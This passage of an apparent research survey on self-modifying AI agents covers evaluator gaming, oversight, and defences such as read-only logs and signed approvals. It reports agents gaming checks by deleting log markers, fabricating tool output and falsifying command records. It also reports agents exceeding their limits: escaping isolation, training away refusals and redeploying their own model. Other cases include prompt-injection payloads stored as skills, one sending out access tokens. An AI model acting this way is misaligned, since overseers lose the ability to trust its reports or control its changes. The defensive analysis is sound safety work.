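$$S(v) = Q(v) + E(v) + \varepsilon,$$

where $Q$ is real ability, $E$ the points gained by exploiting the scorer and $\varepsilon$ luck. A system that keeps the version with the highest $S$ favours a rise in any of the three. If one proposal adds two points of ability and another adds five points through an exploit, the exploit wins. No part of the system has to aim at cheating. If one of several hundred changes happens to exploit the scorer, selection keeps it and later versions inherit it.

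Researchers call this reward hacking. In an ordinary agent it may spoil the result of one task, but in a self-modifying agent it can become part of the harness and affect every task. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists some forms it could take. The system might copy benchmark answers into its prompts, rely on patterns in how the checker expects answers to look, or add code that rewrites outputs to suit the checker.

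Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported an early case of a system defeating the test used to score its changes in their 2025 paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their agents sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as a set of unit tests, and made up the output. The team asked the system to fix this and scored each version with a detector that relied on special markers in the tool logs. One version removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector then reported success, although the problem remained. Because changing the detector's inputs was enough to defeat it, making an evaluator read-only (a defence the next section covers) protects little if the system can still edit the data it reads.

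Models could use ordinary version-control commands to retrieve the leaked answer key in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, without tampering with anything. Of the models Roesner and Kohno tried, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so. The older models in the original Hyperagents experiments may never have used the leak.

A test that is sound for one model can therefore be broken for a stronger one, so a developer who upgrades the model should check the evaluation again. The leak also made Sonnet 4.5 easier to poison, because the model read the poisoned benchmark's reference solutions, which contained the security flaw.

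A single edit can also contain both a real improvement and an exploit. HarnessX improves harnesses by using a single model in four roles to summarise the records, plan changes, write them and criticise them. In one run on GAIA, whose questions require web searches and file reading, an edit that changed a tool, a prompt and a setting raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%. Records from the next round showed that the edit had repaired retrieval for most of the newly solved tasks. On the others, the agent had retrieved nothing and had passed by exploiting patterns in the format the checker accepted. A round later, the model identified the problem in its planning role, and the system restricted the tool to tasks where a second search could confirm the answer.

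The score alone could not have separated the two effects, so someone had to look at how the agent passed each new task. The coding assistant's nightly job could support this kind of review with little effort, since only a few tasks change from fail to pass on a given night. It could save those transcripts for a reviewer and flag any run that read the test files, searched version history or edited a log.

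### Regressions that build up

Many developers add a rule that a change must not make the system worse at anything it could already do. HarnessX uses a strict version that rejects an edit if any previously solved task fails. Each task gets two attempts and counts as solved if either succeeds.

The rule failed on the telecoms part of τ³-Bench, a set of conversations in which an agent must follow a company's rules. Over five consecutive rounds, the system added five reminders of the same general kind to the harness around Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100% by the third, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. A sixth reminder cut it to 80.7%. Compliance had recovered two rounds later, after the system replaced the reminders with a structural change.

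Before the sixth edit, the critic warned that all five previous edits were of the same type, but it approved the edit anyway because the system's predictions had been accurate. Across the five rounds, 41 of 45 predicted changes in task results had come true. That record was mostly evidence of how well the system could predict an edit's gains and gave little assurance about conflicts that nobody had predicted.

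*HarnessX* attributes the failure to the two-attempt rule, which hides gradual decline. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the task counts as solved with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^2.$$

If a task counts as solved when either of two independent attempts succeeds, a task with a 95% success rate per attempt counts as solved 99.8% of the time. Five edits that each lower the per-attempt rate by ten percentage points would bring it to 45%, but the task would still count as solved about 70% of the time, and the test might not have flagged any of the edits.

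This explains the slow decline better than the sudden fall. The 14-point drop came from tasks that went from solved to unsolved, which the rule is meant to catch. The trial run used to approve the sixth edit must have missed those failures, perhaps by chance or because it tested different conditions from the next full round.

In a longer run on GAIA, with GPT-5.4 as the agent's model and a single harness for all tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 73.8% to 49.5% over 15 rounds, even though every accepted edit had passed the no-regression check. The drop was far larger than the margin of error in one round. When the system could keep several harnesses and send each task to the one that suited it, accuracy reached 87.4% and did not decline. However, the system then tests each edit only on the tasks assigned to one harness, so harm to other kinds of task could go unnoticed if the assignments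 later changed.

If a developer compares each version only with the one before it, many small losses can add up unnoticed. The developer can also compare each version with a fixed older one, running each task enough times to measure a success rate instead of a single pass or fail. An edit that lowers the success rate by one percentage point would still go undetected, but ten such edits would produce a measurable ten-point gap. *HarnessX* did not test this remedy, and all its reported gains were measured on the same tasks that guided the edits.

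### Neutral scores and lucky acceptance

The certificate flaw from the poisoned benchmark changes no result on ordinary tasks, so it scores the same as a harmless edit on an evaluation made up of such tasks. How often either passes depends on the rule for accepting changes.

Self-Harness accepts an edit if the pass rate rises on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither. Suppose an edit has no real effect, the luck on each set is independent, and a gain is as likely as a loss. If $t$ is the chance of an exact tie on one set, the edit passes with probability

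$$\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^2 - t^2.$$

An edit with no effect has a 25% chance of passing when there are no ties, and a 33% chance when a third of comparisons are ties. The coding assistant's rule is looser because its automatic half accepts any change that doesn't lower the score, so an edit with no effect passes that check at least 50% of the time. A rule that only rejects lower scores therefore offers little protection against harm that the tasks don't measure.

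Luck affects results more when the test set is small. On SWE-bench Verified, Self-Harness used 33 tasks in its second set, with two attempts at each. The final harness for the model GLM-5 raised the pass rate on this set from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success in 66 attempts. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-Harness, repeat evaluations to reduce the effect of luck. They also accept that higher-stakes changes need stronger gates than a pass-rate rule.

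More attempts make the score more precise, but the evaluation also needs to test security directly if the score doesn't measure it. Roesner and Kohno suggest running standard security scanners on both the benchmark and the evolved agent. Their poisoned agents would have been easy to catch this way because the code those agents wrote openly switched off certificate checks. But scanners detect only patterns that their developers anticipated, so they could miss a subtler flaw.

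### Model reviewers that share the proposer's errors

A language model reviewing a change can object to something no test measures. Still, SICA's committee of three reviewers, each prompted differently, let the unsafe instructions through every time Roesner and Kohno ran the system on their poisoned benchmark.

In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviewers supported making the rule to disable certificate checks "universal and unconditional". They objected to the complexity of the proposals and asked for more testing, but treated the security setting only as a way to pass the benchmark. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent that proposes changes called its own unconditional rule a "security anti-pattern" and suggested going back to conditional advice. The committee replied only that the guidance should be simpler, and the rule stayed because it was the version that passed the tests.

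Reviewers could repeat a proposer's mistake for several reasons. They often read the same diagnosis, which in this case was accurate but didn't mention that ordinary servers have valid certificates, so reviewers would have to think of that themselves. The proposer's explanation also influences what they check. A reviewer who reads "this change fixes five failing downloads" will tend to check whether it does, and may not ask what else it would affect. If an attacker has planted false evidence in the records, reviewers also receive that evidence through the explanation.

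Different prompts do not remove errors that come from the model itself. In HarnessX, the same model fills four roles, including writing the edits and criticising them. Its developers compared this arrangement with a single agent that did all the work under the same acceptance rules. The four-role version scored 87.4% on GAIA and the single agent 86.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison measured accuracy, not safety, but it provides no evidence that giving a model the role of critic adds much independent judgement.

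No study appears to have measured how often a proposer and its reviewer make the same mistake in a self-modification loop. The closest figures come from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which examined reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. These figures don't measure shared errors, because reviewers can also agree when both have found a real fault, but they suggest that adding a person to an AI reviewer would produce a wider range of criticisms than adding a second AI.

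A developer can reduce the overlap by showing the reviewer the proposed change before the explanation. The reviewer could be required to list the change's possible effects, including those on tasks unlike the ones in the benchmark, and then compare its list with the explanation. A reviewer built on another company's model might be more independent, though models trained on similar code may share tendencies. None of the experiments here tested either approach.

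### Advisory reviews and binding vetoes

Roesner and Kohno also added a fourth reviewer to SICA's committee, again running on Qwen3.5-397B. Its only job was to veto any proposal that raised a security problem. In the first generation, it wrote that disabling the check appeared to weaken security, but it still approved the proposal. The reasons it gave were that the change applied only to test environments and that the agent would fail the benchmark with strict checking. The resulting agent wrote unsafe code in half of its solutions to neutral tasks.

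In the next generation, the same reviewer blocked a proposal because it traded security for a better score. It required the agent to try a verified connection before falling back to an unverified one. All of the new agent's solutions to neutral tasks were safe.

The required rule is still weak, because a program that switches to an unverified connection whenever the check fails will also do so when someone intercepts the traffic and presents a false certificate. The test results were good because the agent wrote properly checked code on those tasks, not because the rule was sound. The experiment also covers only two generations of one run, so it can't show how often such a reviewer would catch the flaw.

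Roesner and Kohno suggest, but did not test, a stronger arrangement in which software enforces a veto that is decided without regard to benchmark scores. A system needs both protections. A binding veto alone would not have helped in the first generation, because the reviewer approved the change after considering the score. If the score were hidden but the veto were not binding, the system could still ignore an objection, much as SICA's committee passed over the warning from its own proposing agent.

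For the second protection to work, a developer has to hide both the score and any explanation of which failures the change repairs. The approving reviewer had learned about the benchmark from the proposal, which explained that strict checking would make the agent fail. A reviewer that ignores scores should instead get only the changed files, the security rules and some code that the changed agent wrote for neutral tasks. For the coding assistant, the reviewer would then judge whether the change makes a customer on an ordinary network less safe, regardless of the five-task gain.

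This kind of veto will sometimes block useful changes, such as a narrow, correct exception for a company's internal test servers. The harness could send these cases to an engineer, as long as the change stays out of use until the engineer has reviewed it. The veto also has to come from outside the part of the system that the proposer may edit.

### Human approval and the volume of changes

People know things that are missing from the proposer's evidence. An engineer may know that customers' servers have valid certificates, and so recognise that the benchmark is unusual. But the engineer needs time to think about the change, and AI tools produce changes faster than companies add reviewers.

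He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits to a project, usually for a colleague to review before they are merged. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

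| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Requests approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

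The load on each reviewer doubled, and careful reviewing continued but did not keep pace. The share of requests that received written comments fell from 39% to 21%, but because the number of requests tripled, about 1.7 times as many received written comments as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

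Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures do not prove that these reviews were poor. He and colleagues also found no clear drop in quality. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. But these coarse measures could miss a change that disables a certificate check. Such a change breaks nothing for ordinary users, so nobody would have a reason to reverse it until someone noticed or exploited the flaw.

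The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and the changes it examined were to ordinary software, not to the AI tools themselves. It is still relevant to the coding assistant's morning review. If the number of patches tripled while the company's number of engineers grew by half, reviewers could end up approving most patches with a quick click, even though the stage would still officially count as human approval.

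Working with AI may also weaken human judgement. The survey *Agentic Evolution* drew on nearly 100 studies from psychology, education and labour economics. It found that people who use AI in its default form, without support designed to keep them thinking, can lose some of their ability to judge results independently. According to the survey, the strongest reported results from self-evolving systems come where a fixed checker, independent of the system, can verify the work. Where no such checker exists, reliable evolution seems to depend on human feedback, which is scarce.

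Some evidence suggests that even limited supervision can greatly reduce self-evolving systems' decline in safety while leaving performance stable. Shi, He and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards Healthy Evolution*, where they supervised two open-source systems at different stages and tested them on coding, mathematics and safety. Supervision worked best when it checked the systems' outputs, and more frequent checks brought diminishing benefits.

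However, the supervisor in these experiments was a language model imitating a person. It didn't get tired, have other work waiting or learn to trust the system after many good patches. The results are better evidence of where to put supervision than of how well people would carry it out.

The finding about outputs is consistent with the SICA result, so an engineer reviewing the assistant's patches should also see a few programs written by the changed assistant. The company could also limit the number of proposals to what engineers have time to review. If an engineer has an hour each morning and a proper review takes ten minutes, the overnight job should submit six proposals and hold any others. If unreviewed changes were approved automatically after a deadline, a shortage of reviewers would lead to changes being kept without review.

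### The chance that one of many harmful proposals passes

A check that almost always works can still fail over many nights. If each harmful proposal passes with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a check misses each harmful proposal with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance that it misses at least one of $n = 200$ is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. An attacker who could cause one harmful proposal a night would have an even chance of success after 69 nights and would reach 200 proposals in under seven months. To keep the total risk below 5% over 200 proposals, the company would need a check that misses only about one harmful proposal in 3,900.

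The 1% figure is too low for harm that the tests don't measure. Under the coding assistant's automatic rule, a proposal with no effect on scores passes at least half the time. With three harmful proposals of this kind, the chance that at least one passes is at least 87.5%.

Independence means that the verdict on one proposal gives no information about the verdict on the next. In practice, similar proposals tend to meet the same fate. Suppose the 200 harmful proposals fall into groups, with the same verdict for every proposal in a group and independent verdicts between groups:

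| Groups | Chance that at least one proposal passes | Average number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 200 groups of 1 | 87% | 2 |
| 20 groups of 10 | 18% | 2 |
| 1 group of 200 | 1% | 2 |

Correlation makes a breach less likely but larger if one happens. In the last row, the check has a 99% chance of stopping all 200 proposals and a 1% chance of letting them all in.

Risk rises when different checks tend to miss the same proposals. Suppose the tests, a model reviewer and an engineer each miss 10% of harmful proposals. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same proposal 0.1% of the time, and the chance of a breach over 200 harmful proposals is about 18%. If they all miss the same 10%, two of the checks add nothing, and a breach is almost certain. Reviewers who rely on the same diagnosis are somewhere between these extremes.

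The formula also assumes that $p$ stays constant, but a proposer can learn from rejection. Self-Harness supplies summaries of earlier attempts for each new proposal, and HarnessX lets its critic ask for one revision. This feedback helps the system improve good ideas, but it can also help it find wording that gets a bad idea approved. When a reviewer's verdicts vary, as those of SICA's security reviewer did, each resubmission gives the proposer another chance of approval. The harness can limit this by treating a reworded proposal as the same proposal, keeping the earlier objection attached to it, and requiring an engineer's decision after a second rejection.

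## Changes that weaken the safeguards around self-modification

Most changes a self-modifying system proposes alter how it does a task. If the nightly coding assistant adopts a worse way of searching repositories, later tests may reveal the problem. But a change to a test, log, permission or approval rule alters how the system judges every later change, so the usual checks may not reveal the damage. Replacing the underlying model can have the same effect, because that model often writes the diagnoses and reviews the proposals.

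Suppose the assistant could edit the tests that score it. Write $S_e(v)$ for the score of version $v$ on tests $e$. If one edit replaces the version with $v'$ and the tests with $e'$, the apparent gain is

$$S_{e'}(v') - S_e(v) = \big[S_e(v') - S_e(v)\big] + \big[S_{e'}(v') - S_e(v')\big].$$

When a system's edit changes the tests used to score it, part of the gain in its score is what the old tests would have measured, and the rest comes from changing the tests. An edit that made the tests accept incomplete output might raise the pass rate from 60% to 66% without the system solving any more tasks, and a rule that accepts any edit that raises the score would keep it. Scoring both versions on the old tests removes the part that comes from changing the tests, as long as the system can't edit the old ones.

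Safeguards also take time and money. Lin and colleagues, in their survey of self-evolving systems, argue that selection therefore tends to favour versions that drop them. For example, under the utility formula of SICA, the coding agent with an editable overseer, if the overseer cost 40 cents per problem, deleting it would raise the agent's utility by 0.01, as much as two more percentage points on the benchmark. SICA is not known to have done this.

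### A looser test, a new tool and a disabled approval

Several small edits can remove a safeguard that no single edit would remove. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that first edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval that governed the tool. The paper calls this pattern "progressive envelope degradation", where the envelope is the set of constraints the harness puts on a model.

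The coding assistant could reach the same result with an honest reason for every step. Some runs fail because a slow command leaves the output unfinished, so the assistant relaxes the test. Others fail because a package is missing, so it adds an installation tool that can write to disk. At night nobody is awake to approve the tool's use, so the assistant removes the approval requirement. An engineer who compared each version only with the previous one would see three small repairs. Together, they let the assistant install software without consent, and they weaken a test that might have caught the consequences.

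In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) through which injected text could make the coding assistant change its own settings and run commands without asking the user.

A model's behaviour can depend heavily on these constraints. In preliminary experiments that Gertler and colleagues cite, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their assigned scope could be more than 100 times lower under a production harness and system prompt than in its research evaluation set-up. The result comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation. Still, an edit that removed the relevant parts of such a harness could presumably undo much of the benefit without changing the model.

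### A coding agent that replaced its own model

A system can also alter its safeguards in response to an ordinary complaint. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security lab Irregular, reports an experiment with two copies of a model loaded from the same saved weights. One copy ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that the agent maintained.

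The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. At first it got every held-out query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries. They did not mention training, changing the model or deploying a new one. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, the model's weights, and training and deployment tools.

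The agent identified the shared model as the cause. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples) and deployed the new version, which then powered both the application and future instances of the agent. No attacker was involved, and the users' complaint was true.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or repository suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably. The experiment shows that the behaviour can arise from routine maintenance. It is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in practice, since many coding agents have no access to their own weights.

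Irregular also tested what such an update could change besides the answers to kelp queries. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the researchers planted six invented values in the training data for Alibaba's Qwen model. Without access to the original data, the new model later reproduced three of them: an access key, an email address and a home address. A company whose agent trained on customers' records could leak those records in the same way, even after deleting them.

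In another test, the researchers trained the model to refuse questions about a list of fictional competitors. They then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent wrote a program that contained the names and used a loop to generate training examples, so it didn't need the model to answer the questions directly. Training on these examples removed the refusal. Irregular expects agents to find similar workarounds "without human assistance" in future, which suggests that people helped at some point in this test.

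The refusal test shows how a safeguard can look like a fault. Users complain about refusals whether or not the developer intended them, and a diagnosis based on complaints won't include the developer's reasons for refusing. A system that is allowed to repair its own model therefore needs a list of behaviours to preserve, stored where the repair process cannot change it.

Irregular recommends controls over whether the agent may change the model at all, and over how the changed model is evaluated and approved before anyone uses it. An agent may have permission to train models and to deploy software even though nobody has authorised it to deploy a model it trained. A company could enforce this limit by keeping the deployment credentials in a separate service that accepts only approved models.

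One experiment suggests that developers should restrict who can write to the weights that the live system loads, as well as removing the training tools. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, with training tools switched off, in a study at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The experiment covered only one model family, nobody appears to have replicated it, and smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The Illinois team asks for a person to approve every model made in this way.

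### Forty payloads against OpenClaw and Hermes

Lin and colleagues compared OpenClaw and Hermes, two popular open-source assistants that handle approval differently. Both run on a user's own computer or server, connect to messaging services, keep memories and use skills. OpenClaw learns through optional plug-ins and asks the user to approve new skills. In Hermes, a background agent reviews the conversation every few turns and writes new skills without asking the user.

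The team prepared 40 attack payloads, ten each against integrity, confidentiality, availability and privacy, and ran each one three times with GPT-5. In one case, an instruction injected into a document led Hermes's background agent to write a tool that looked like an access token checker but also sent the tokens to an outside address. The team designed another payload to remove the assistant's guardrails.

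| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| What starts learning | An optional plug-in, if the reward is high enough | A built-in review every few turns |
| What it stores from experience | Data | Executable skills |
| Security scan | All new skills | Only skills installed from a hub, by default |
| Treatment of memories | Removes sensitive text | Keeps raw text |
| Approval of new skills | The user | None |
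| Payloads stored through learning | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

All 40 payloads persisted in Hermes when they passed through the background review. Hermes's scanner blocked one payload, but on the separate route through which users install skills from a hub. It also flagged three others on that route in some runs but didn't stop them. The paper's abstract attributes the block to the learning route, but the detailed results contradict this. OpenClaw stored none of the payloads because it queued every one for the user's consent.

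The experiment measured whether a payload persisted, not whether it caused harm. It does show that a scanner gives no protection on a route that bypasses it. Turning the scanner on for Hermes's background review might not have helped much, since the scanner stopped only one payload in 40 where it did run.

The two products in the table differ in what triggers learning, what they store, what they scan and who approves it, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. This is reason to doubt Lin and colleagues' description of the study as a controlled comparison that isolates the effect of how a product evolves. Their categories also build in part of the result. They define an "evolution-native" product, such as Hermes, as one that learns without explicit approval and exempts its own skills from scanning, so attacks through its learning route will by definition face neither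 scanning nor approval.

The estimate of the difference in attack surface is also inconsistent. It compares how many cells each product activates in a grid of system parts and lifecycle stages. One count gives Hermes four cells and OpenClaw two, a ratio of 2, while another gives seven and two, a ratio of 3.5. Neither ratio measures how likely or how damaging an attack would be.

OpenClaw's result depends most on a step that the experiment left out: nobody answered the approval requests. If a user approves a share $a$ of harmful requests, the expected number of payloads stored is

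$$40a.$$

A user who rejected every request would store no payloads, and one who approved half would store 20. Users might approve many of them if they read a summary written by the same agent that read the attacker's text, for the same reasons that human and model reviewers miss errors elsewhere. The comparison therefore supports only the narrower claim that an enforced approval step keeps a payload out until someone responds to the request. A better experiment would add OpenClaw's queue to Hermes, leave everything else unchanged and have real users decide what to approve.

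### Read-only tests, logs and settings

Developers can protect a safeguard by storing it where the system can't modify it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox for grading scripts and logs, because agents with access to them have weakened tests and deleted records. A written rule in the agent's instructions is a poor substitute because the model may ignore it, whereas operating system permissions block writes regardless of what the model does.

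Another team put this into practice. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, describe AHE, a system in which one agent attempts coding tasks, a second analyses the attempts and a third edits the harness. The editing agent can change seven kinds of file:

- the system prompt
- tool descriptions
- the code of the tools
- middleware, which runs between the model's steps
- skills
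- the settings of helper agents
- long-term memory

The system cannot change the run records, the program that traces them, the verifier that scores them or the model's settings. It also cannot delete the original system prompt. These limits rule out easy ways to raise the score, such as switching off the verifier, choosing a stronger model or allowing more reasoning.

Even with these limits, AHE raised the pass rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours on GPT-5.4. Codex, a harness that OpenAI's engineers designed by hand, reached 71.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which AHE had not used for its edits, the new harness scored 75.6% against 75.2% for the original and used 12% fewer tokens. The experiment shows that a useful gain was possible within the limits, but not how the gain would have differed without them, because the agent had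 no access to the verifier in any run.

Each edit in AHE comes with a prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it may break. In the next round, the system compares the predictions with the results and reverses edits that don't work. The editing agent predicted 51.4% of the tasks it went on to fix, about five times as many as random guessing would. It predicted only 11.1% of the tasks it broke, about twice the random rate. An agent's own list of risks is therefore a weak basis for approving its edits.

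AHE also applies its edits before testing them, so a bad edit stays in the harness for a full round before AHE can use the results to reject it. This does little harm in a closed benchmark, but the coding assistant's customers would be using the bad version during that round. Because AHE judges edits only by task results, disabling certificate checks would not in itself lead AHE to reverse an edit. AHE's developers say that its guardrails are incomplete and call the system a controlled research prototype. They did not test it against an attacker.

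The records that a verifier reads need protection too, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's removal of its log markers showed. The coding assistant's harness should therefore let only the sandbox, where the commands run, write the command log. If a tool that the assistant may edit wrote the log, that tool could record one command and run another.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into outside systems. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found the agents had shared ways to make recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. Some agents also tried to alter earlier entries in the record, but the investigators did not establish that any succeeded.

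Gertler and colleagues recommend an append-only record of changes, where software can add entries but cannot edit or delete them. Each entry would give the old and new values, who requested the change, who authorised it, how long it was in effect and whether anyone reversed it. Because an agent might make a change without triggering an entry, a separate program should also inspect the settings in force and compare them with the record. In the three-edit sequence, this program would find that the tool no longer needed approval, whether or not the agent had logged the edit.

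### Limits on what an edit may permit

A developer can also forbid any automatic edit that widens the system's privileges. Let $P_t$ be the set of permissions that version $t$ holds. The rule is

$$P_{t+1} \subseteq P_t,$$

so each new version may keep or lose permissions but never gain one. A person has to grant any addition. This blocks the second edit in Gertler and colleagues' sequence, and it blocks the third if the rule counts acting without approval as a permission.

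A weaker rule might let each edit add a few permissions, say $k$. After $n$ edits, the system could hold up to $kn$ new permissions. At one new permission a night, it would gain 30 in a month, even though every edit passed its check. Lin and colleagues call this incremental privilege escalation and cite work on agents that gained privileges through a series of small steps.

The strict rule also has gaps, because a list of permissions doesn't cover every way of combining them. The coding assistant is allowed to read customers' code and to connect to the internet to download packages, so a new skill could send the code to a website without needing any new permission. Irregular's agent combined training and deployment similarly. A developer therefore has to give each new skill its own smaller set of permissions and specify which combinations always need a person's consent.

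The software that enforces the rule also needs protection at two levels. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the sandbox, which determines what a process can reach, from the permission model, which determines what it may do there without asking. A process inside a sound sandbox can still delete every file in its workspace if its permissions allow it, and strict permissions can't restrain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. An edit to either can therefore make the system less safe even if the other stays intact.

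### Approval of one exact change

An approval protects the system only if the approved change is the one that takes effect. In a rug-pull attack, a tool changes after somebody has vetted it but is still trusted. The coding assistant's job could fail in a similar way if an engineer approved a patch at nine o'clock and the job installed whatever the patch file contained at noon.

A cryptographic hash prevents such a swap. It is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and any alteration to the file produces a different fingerprint. The approval service would sign the fingerprint of everything that affects the result:

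$$h = H(\text{current version}, \text{change}, \text{dependencies}, \text{model}).$$

Just before the commit, a separate program recomputes $h$ and installs the change only if the result matches the signed value. The assistant must not be able to edit either program or access the signing key.

The fingerprint should include the current version because edits can interact. In AHE's experiments, adding the new memory, tools or middleware alone to the original harness raised the pass rate, and the three separate gains add up to 11.1 points. The complete new harness gained only 7.3 points. If the assistant merges another edit after the engineer's review, the approved patch will go into a system that nobody has tested, so the approval should lapse.

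A hash can't establish that a change is safe, and it covers only the content that was hashed. If an approved skill downloads code each time it runs, the owner of that code can change it without changing the skill's hash. To prevent this, the developer has to include the code in the approved package and block the skill from downloading more.

A signed build record also protects the process that turns an approved change into a running system. The build service records the source files, dependencies, tests and tools it used, then signs the record with a key that neither the assistant nor the proposed code can use. Before installation, another program checks that the tested, approved and built versions match. In the Cline compromise, the publishing job could load altered files from a shared cache, so a record of the source code alone would not have shown them. Recording the fingerprint of every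 cached file and checking it against a trusted list could have exposed the substitution.

These measures would change which of the coding assistant's proposals may take effect overnight. The company could sort proposals by what they affect, instead of holding only harness changes for an engineer. A skill that runs with no new permissions could still take effect automatically, while a prompt line that tells the assistant when to ask for consent would wait for an engineer. Software outside the assistant should do the sorting, because the assistant could otherwise describe a change to a safeguard as a change to a task method.

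### Improvement around a fixed core

Preventing a system from changing part of itself may limit how much it can improve. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* presents the argument that a system can never improve beyond the limits of an improvement mechanism that people wrote and the system can't change. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored close to zero on tasks outside programming unless people adapted it by hand. Hyperagents, which can rewrite the part that proposes changes, raised their test score on predicting which papers a conference would accept from 0 to 0.710, above an established fixed system's 0.630. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

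These results are good evidence for letting a system change how it generates proposals, but weaker evidence for letting it change how it judges them, because the main Hyperagents experiments kept the evaluation and the choice of parents fixed. A developer can give the proposer wide freedom and still keep the tests, logs, permissions and approval outside its reach. However, an editable proposer may learn to exploit weaknesses in a fixed judge.

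A fixed core also becomes outdated, because tests can stop being sound as the model improves, and limits tuned to one model may not suit the next. AHE gained 7.3 points with GPT-5.4 at the reasoning setting used for its evolution, but only 2.3 when the same model reasoned for longer, partly because more attempts ran out of time. People therefore have to update the core, through a separate process that the system can't start or approve. After each update, they should score both the current version and an older reference version on the new tests, so that a change in the tests isn't mistaken for a change in ability.

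Attackers may adapt faster than people can update the core, so there is a case for defences that also evolve. HARD, for example, rewrites its own checks after analysing failed runs. But false evidence in those runs could lead it to remove a check that works.

One compromise is to let the defence add checks automatically but never remove them. If $e(v)$ is 1 when version $v$ passes the existing checks and $c(v)$ is 1 when it passes a new one, the combined rule is

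$$e'(v) = e(v)\,c(v).$$

Adding a new check to the old ones can't let in a change that they would have stopped, because any version they rejected still fails. This holds only if the new check can do nothing except return a pass or fail. A check is also code, and one with network access or write permission could do harm while it runs, so it needs its own sandbox.

No published experiment described here has tested this arrangement. It would also let attackers use false evidence to block useful changes, including a repair for a real security flaw. Checks would accumulate, and some would eventually conflict or reject almost everything. An engineer would have to review them regularly and decide which to remove, with the same care as for any other change that weakens the safeguards.

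## How a bad change persists, spreads and is removed

When a harmful change gets past evaluation and approval, the system uses it to do its work and to write later changes. Deleting the original change may then repair only part of the damage. For decades, programmers have known a version of this problem in compilers, the programs that translate source code into the binary code a computer runs.

### Thompson's compiler attack

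Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler can carry a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code. Programmers write the C compiler in C and use each version to compile the next. Thompson began with a harmless example. To add a symbol for the vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's character code, 11, into the source and compiles it once. The programmer can then replace the number with the symbol, because the newly compiled version already translates the symbol into 11. Every later compiler inherits the number, even though it no longer appears in the source.

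The attack works in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password the attacker knows.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces whenever it compiles that source.
3. The attacker compiles all this with the normal compiler and installs the result as the official one.
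4. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source.
5. Whenever someone compiles the clean source, the installed compiler puts both pieces back.

Reading a compiler's source code doesn't reveal Thompson's attack, and recompiling that source with the compromised compiler doesn't remove it. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

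### From compilers to self-modified agents

Each version in a lineage of self-modified agents also helps to build the next, so a flaw can outlive whatever caused it. But Thompson's compiler actively reinserts its backdoor, and does so every time. A harmful instruction in an agent's prompt usually just stays there until an edit removes it. If each generation drops the instruction with probability $r$, independently of the others, it survives $n$ generations with probability

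$$(1-r)^n.$$

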